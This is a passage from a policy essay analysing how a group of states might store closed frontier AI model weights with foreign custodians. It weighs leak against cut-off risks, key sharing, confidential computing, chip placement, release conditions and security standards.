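- leaked = Σ C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians out of n. Full copies are the case k = 1.

On these numbers, 2-of-3 key shares have a lower risk of both a cut-off and a leak than a single copy. Three full copies lower the risk of a cut-off by 9.9 percentage points but raise the risk of a leak by 3.9 points, so they are better than a single copy only if a leak is less than about two and a half times as harmful as a cut-off. They are better than key shares only if a cut-off is more than twice as harmful as a leak. That seems unlikely for a closed frontier model, because a leak is permanent, while a cut-off can end, as the one in June 2026 did after 19 days.

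### When custodians refuse together

Russia's reserves were in several countries in 2022, and the governments froze them together. To allow for this, suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the host governments refuse access together. If r is the chance of being cut off when there is no joint refusal, the overall chance is 0.05 + 0.95r, which is 14.5% for one copy, 5.1% for three full copies and 7.7% for 2-of-3 key shares. The leak risks stay the same.

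With three full copies, almost all of the remaining risk of a cut-off comes from the custodians all refusing access together. Adding a fourth custodian from the same set of allies would therefore lower the chance of a cut-off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but raise the chance of a leak by almost two points.

A custodian outside the alliance helps much more, but only if it holds a full copy. If one of the three copies is in a country that would not join the others in blocking access, the chance of a cut-off falls from 5.1% to 0.6%. Moving one of three key shares there does not help, because the two allied custodians can still block access together. The group would have to place at least as many shares outside the alliance as are needed to unlock the weights. If there are two custodians inside the alliance and two outside, and any two shares unlock the weights, the chance of a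 cut-off is 1.3% and the chance of a leak is 0.23%. However, the two outside custodians could then unlock the weights without asking anyone, and a government that refuses to follow the allies' policy may also be less careful with their secrets.

The assumed 5% chance that a custodian refuses may be much too low. The group needs its copies only after the supplier has stopped the service, and the government that made it stop will probably be pressing the custodians too. If each copy left the United States under an American export licence, the US government could order every holder to stop using it. Suppose such pressure raises each custodian's chance of refusing to 50%, and that custodians decide independently. Three full copies then leave a 12.5% chance of a cut-off, while 2-of-3 key shares leave 50%, the same as a single copy. If the chance of refusal is above 50%, key shares are more likely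 to fail than a single copy.

The gold cases suggest choosing custodians whose governments decide independently of each other. For weights, the group has to ask how each government would respond if the supplier's government objected. A custodian that controls something the supplier needs can more easily resist such an objection. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance written after a June 2026 workshop, lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres and a large market as sources of this leverage. It warns that a state may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives.

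A selective cut-off would be harder still to handle. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the supplier's government can restore access for some countries and not others. If only one member of the group lost the service, the rest would have to decide whether to release the weights and risk their own access. The member's own partners might then be the custodians most likely to refuse.

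### After the custodians unlock the weights

The 0.12% leak figure covers only the key. A thief can also steal the weights from the developer, or from the computers that run them after a release. Once two custodians combine their shares, the receiving machines hold an unencrypted full copy, with the same 2% leak risk assumed for a full copy.

A release may be impossible to undo, because a group that promises to delete the weights when the service returns can't prove that it kept no copy. Legal terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's published models, which people allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

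Protected hardware could make a release reversible. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip can also send a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Custodians could check this statement and then release the decryption key directly to the chip, so that no person handled it. If they later withdrew their approval, the chip could delete the key, and nobody would have a usable copy.

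Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, explain that confidential computing lets a company run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof module built to hold weights eighth.

A group of states wants the model to keep running after the developer has received an order to stop it. If the chips holding a copy abroad need the developer's approval each time they start, the order will stop that copy too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related proposal, model locking, in which chips encrypt a model during training so that it runs only on authorised chips after an oversight body supplies a key. This has the same drawback for depositors, because their copy still can't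 run without outside approval.

The aim is to slow the release of dangerous models, but whoever holds the key can also stop a model that a depositor already relies on. The group would need an arrangement in which the custodians' key shares are enough on their own to unlock the model.

The chip's manufacturer would still have some control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, requires AI chips to accept only basic software that the manufacturer has signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a stricter control, in which chips would slow down or stop without regular signed approval from outside. A group that ran its copy on such chips would escape an order to the developer but would depend on whoever approves the chips.

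Current protected hardware is also a better defence against a hacker or a dishonest employee than against a host government that is determined to take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, and a custodian has the chips in its own building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list tamper-resistant hardware and shared control of models among the field's unsolved problems.

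Another approach never puts the whole model in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which each participant holds one part of the model, does its share of the computation and passes the result on. The system keeps changing the parts so that those an attacker collects at different times don't fit together, while the current parts still work together as the original model did. For states, the weakness is availability. If three custodians each held a third of the model and nobody held a spare, any one of them could stop it, so the chance of a cut-off would be 27.1%, the same as when all three key shares are needed.

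### Chips at the site

Weights are of little use far from suitable computers, just as gold is of little use in a vault far from buyers. Computing power at the site therefore matters for weights as tradability does for gold. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to run them.

The weights are easy to store. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on a single large drive at one byte each. But running such a model for many users takes a data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could build enough capacity for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training frontier models, but far more than the €7.7 million Germany spent moving 674 tonnes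 of gold.

Spreading the key does little good if the chips are all in one country. Suppose three custodians hold 2-of-3 key shares but only one has enough chips. The group then needs that custodian and at least one of the other two, so its chance of being cut off is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9%, slightly higher than the 10% with a single full copy.

The group must also consider who owns the chips. The same order that cuts off the original service could also cut off capacity rented from an American cloud company. Chips that the custodian owns should keep working, but it may be unable to buy more. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and even the European Union's planned data centres depend on imported chips. So the custodian needs to acquire its chips before a crisis, and the group has to agree in advance which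 users come first if there aren't enough.

Hosting foreign-owned chips can also give a state leverage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. One idea is to house American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A group of importing states might get similar protection by hosting part of a developer's service, since a cut-off would then put the developer's own chips at risk. This would deter a cut-off without requiring anyone to hand over weights. If deterrence failed, though, the group would have chips but no model to run on them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

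### Who can order a release, and when

To avoid a dispute like the one over Venezuela's London gold, a group of states should name in advance the office in each member state whose orders custodians will follow, and say how a successor takes over.

Key shares reduce this problem. Suppose three members each hold one share, and any two shares unlock the weights. If two rival governments claim to rule one member, the other two members can still unlock the weights. Neither rival can do so alone, and no court has to decide between them. If each member holds a full copy instead, whoever controls the custodian's building in the divided country has the complete weights.

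The group and the developer also need to agree on when the custodians may release the weights. Patell and Guest identify timing as a basic difficulty with any escrow. If the condition is too strict, the weights may arrive too late, which is also a risk for Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland, and if it is too loose, members might open the weights to avoid paying for the service. A condition that anyone can check, such as the service being unavailable in a member state for seven days, would leave less room for dispute. A neutral state could certify that the condition had been met, as Algeria did for the release of Iran's assets in 1981.

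### Rehearsals and inspections

A group with deposited weights has to practise more steps than the Dutch central bank did with its gold. It has to collect valid orders, combine the key shares, decrypt the file, load the model and serve real users at the expected scale. During a cut-off, staff who have never run the model would probably lose days to ordinary technical faults.

A rehearsal with the real weights creates the unencrypted copy that key shares are meant to prevent, unless the rehearsal takes place inside protected hardware. The group could do most of its practice with a published model of similar size, such as Kimi K3, because nobody gains anything by stealing it. The group would then need to test the real file only occasionally.

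Between rehearsals, a custodian can check the file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if even one digit of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer recorded at the start, the copy is intact. But a hash check can't show that nobody has duplicated the file, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The Bundesbank doesn't have this problem with gold, because a bar in its vault can't also be somewhere else. To find out whether weights have been copied, inspectors have to check who entered the building, what left it and how much data crossed its network connections, and even perfect records are only indirect evidence.

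A matching hash also does not prove that the developer deposited the model it sells. The developer might hand over a weaker version, by mistake or on purpose. While the service is still running, the group can test for this by sending the same questions to the service and the deposited copy and comparing the answers.

### Replacing models as they age

A refiner can recast an old gold bar, but a stored model loses much of its value within months. It still works as well as it did on the first day, but other models overtake it and rivals learn to match it with less computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need only an eighth as much after two years, even without better chips.

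A state needs no one's permission to use published models, so a deposit of a closed model's weights is worth having only while the closed model is clearly better. In July 2026 the gap was still large for some tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment of how well the published model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 cases. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

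These results also matter for defence, because defenders want to find the same flaws first. But Woodward and Rogoyski, who call an older capability "a floor, not parity", add that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model.

A deposit therefore needs regular replacement to stay useful, and each replacement requires the supplier's cooperation and possibly a new export licence. A supplier can slowly cut the group off by sending no new versions, without touching the copies already abroad. If the contract sets a date for each delivery, the group can at least treat a missed one as a warning that it has perhaps a few months to find an alternative.

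A custodian that keeps every old version of a model also has more to lose in a theft. With 2-of-3 key shares, two custodians can make an old file unreadable by destroying their shares, even if the third keeps its own. The others have to trust that the two destroyed their shares, because proving it is the same problem as proving that nobody made a copy.

### Licensed holders or a few guarded sites

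Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a partnership with companies. The partnership could host the model at a central site and let users in the member countries access it over the internet. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensed bodies to stop them from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes.

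Monitoring copies of model weights would be harder than monitoring uranium. Inspectors can weigh fuel to check whether any is missing, but they have no equivalent check for an illicit copy of a model, because copying leaves the original in place.

Belfield takes the danger of espionage seriously, citing Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield responds that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its allies, and that the partnership's computers would be in the United States under American protection. This is a reasonable answer for training, but once the weights were sent to the licensed bodies, their safety would depend on each country's own security.

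The case against placing copies in several countries starts from the need to know how people use a model. Scher and Thiergart argue that many possible agreements on AI would require governments to monitor every running copy. They see promise in keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also propose gathering AI chips into monitored facilities, under an agreement led by the United States and China. They fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. For anyone who shares that fear, a leak of a sufficiently advanced model could do more harm than any loss of access, and each extra site is another place where a leak could happen.

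States without a frontier developer can reply that the few sites would probably be in the United States or China, which would leave them as dependent as before. Supporters of concentration could offer them guaranteed remote access instead. But the Stanford memo reports doubts that American guarantees are credible, and says the June 2026 order strengthened fears of an American "kill switch". A promise of access would therefore need something to make it credible.

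The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the number of sites and the number of governments can be chosen separately. Three sites in three countries would still be few enough to inspect closely. But each would have to be safer than a single site to keep the overall risk of a leak from rising. In the worked example, three full copies would carry the same 2% leak risk as one only if each custodian cut its own risk from 2% to about 0.67%.

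### What security standards allow in 2026

Thiergart and colleagues' draft, to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, indicates what such protection would take. It is meant to let AI companies reach, by 2028 or 2029, the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. The draft assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders.

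The draft requires computers with direct access to the most sensitive weights to be inside a single building, but a company may have several such buildings. The buildings must not have a direct network connection to each other, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. A new version of a model would therefore reach a foreign custodian by guarded courier, much as gold does. The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations and suggests enforcing this by splitting a key between them, which could also work between countries.

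Another protection in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. The draft leaves the figure open, but at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost 11 months to extract 2.8 terabytes of weights. The limit works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights, but a custodian serving a whole country would have to set it far higher. The draft also prohibits all outside network connections, because it is written for models that a company uses internally. A custodian could follow such rules while storing an encrypted copy, but would have to relax them to serve hospitals and ministries. The weights would therefore be least secure during the emergency for which the group had stored them.

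Vetting staff may be harder than securing buildings. According to the draft, companies probably cannot vet employees well enough without government help, and how to screen people who are not US citizens remains an open question. Most of a foreign custodian's employees would not be US citizens. Agreements on classified information offer a partial model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes how the European Union's agreements with Britain and the United States require each side to protect the other's secrets as well as its own and to store them in secure facilities. A custodian agreement could copy these duties and add regular inspections by the developer's government.

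Buildings, chips and vetting take years, so a group that began in late 2026 would be very unlikely to have a site of this standard before 2028. In the meantime, it could store published models, which carry no added risk of theft, and ask developers for closed models that are a generation old. These older models would be less useful than the newest one if access were cut off, but their theft would do less harm, and developers might be more willing to share them.
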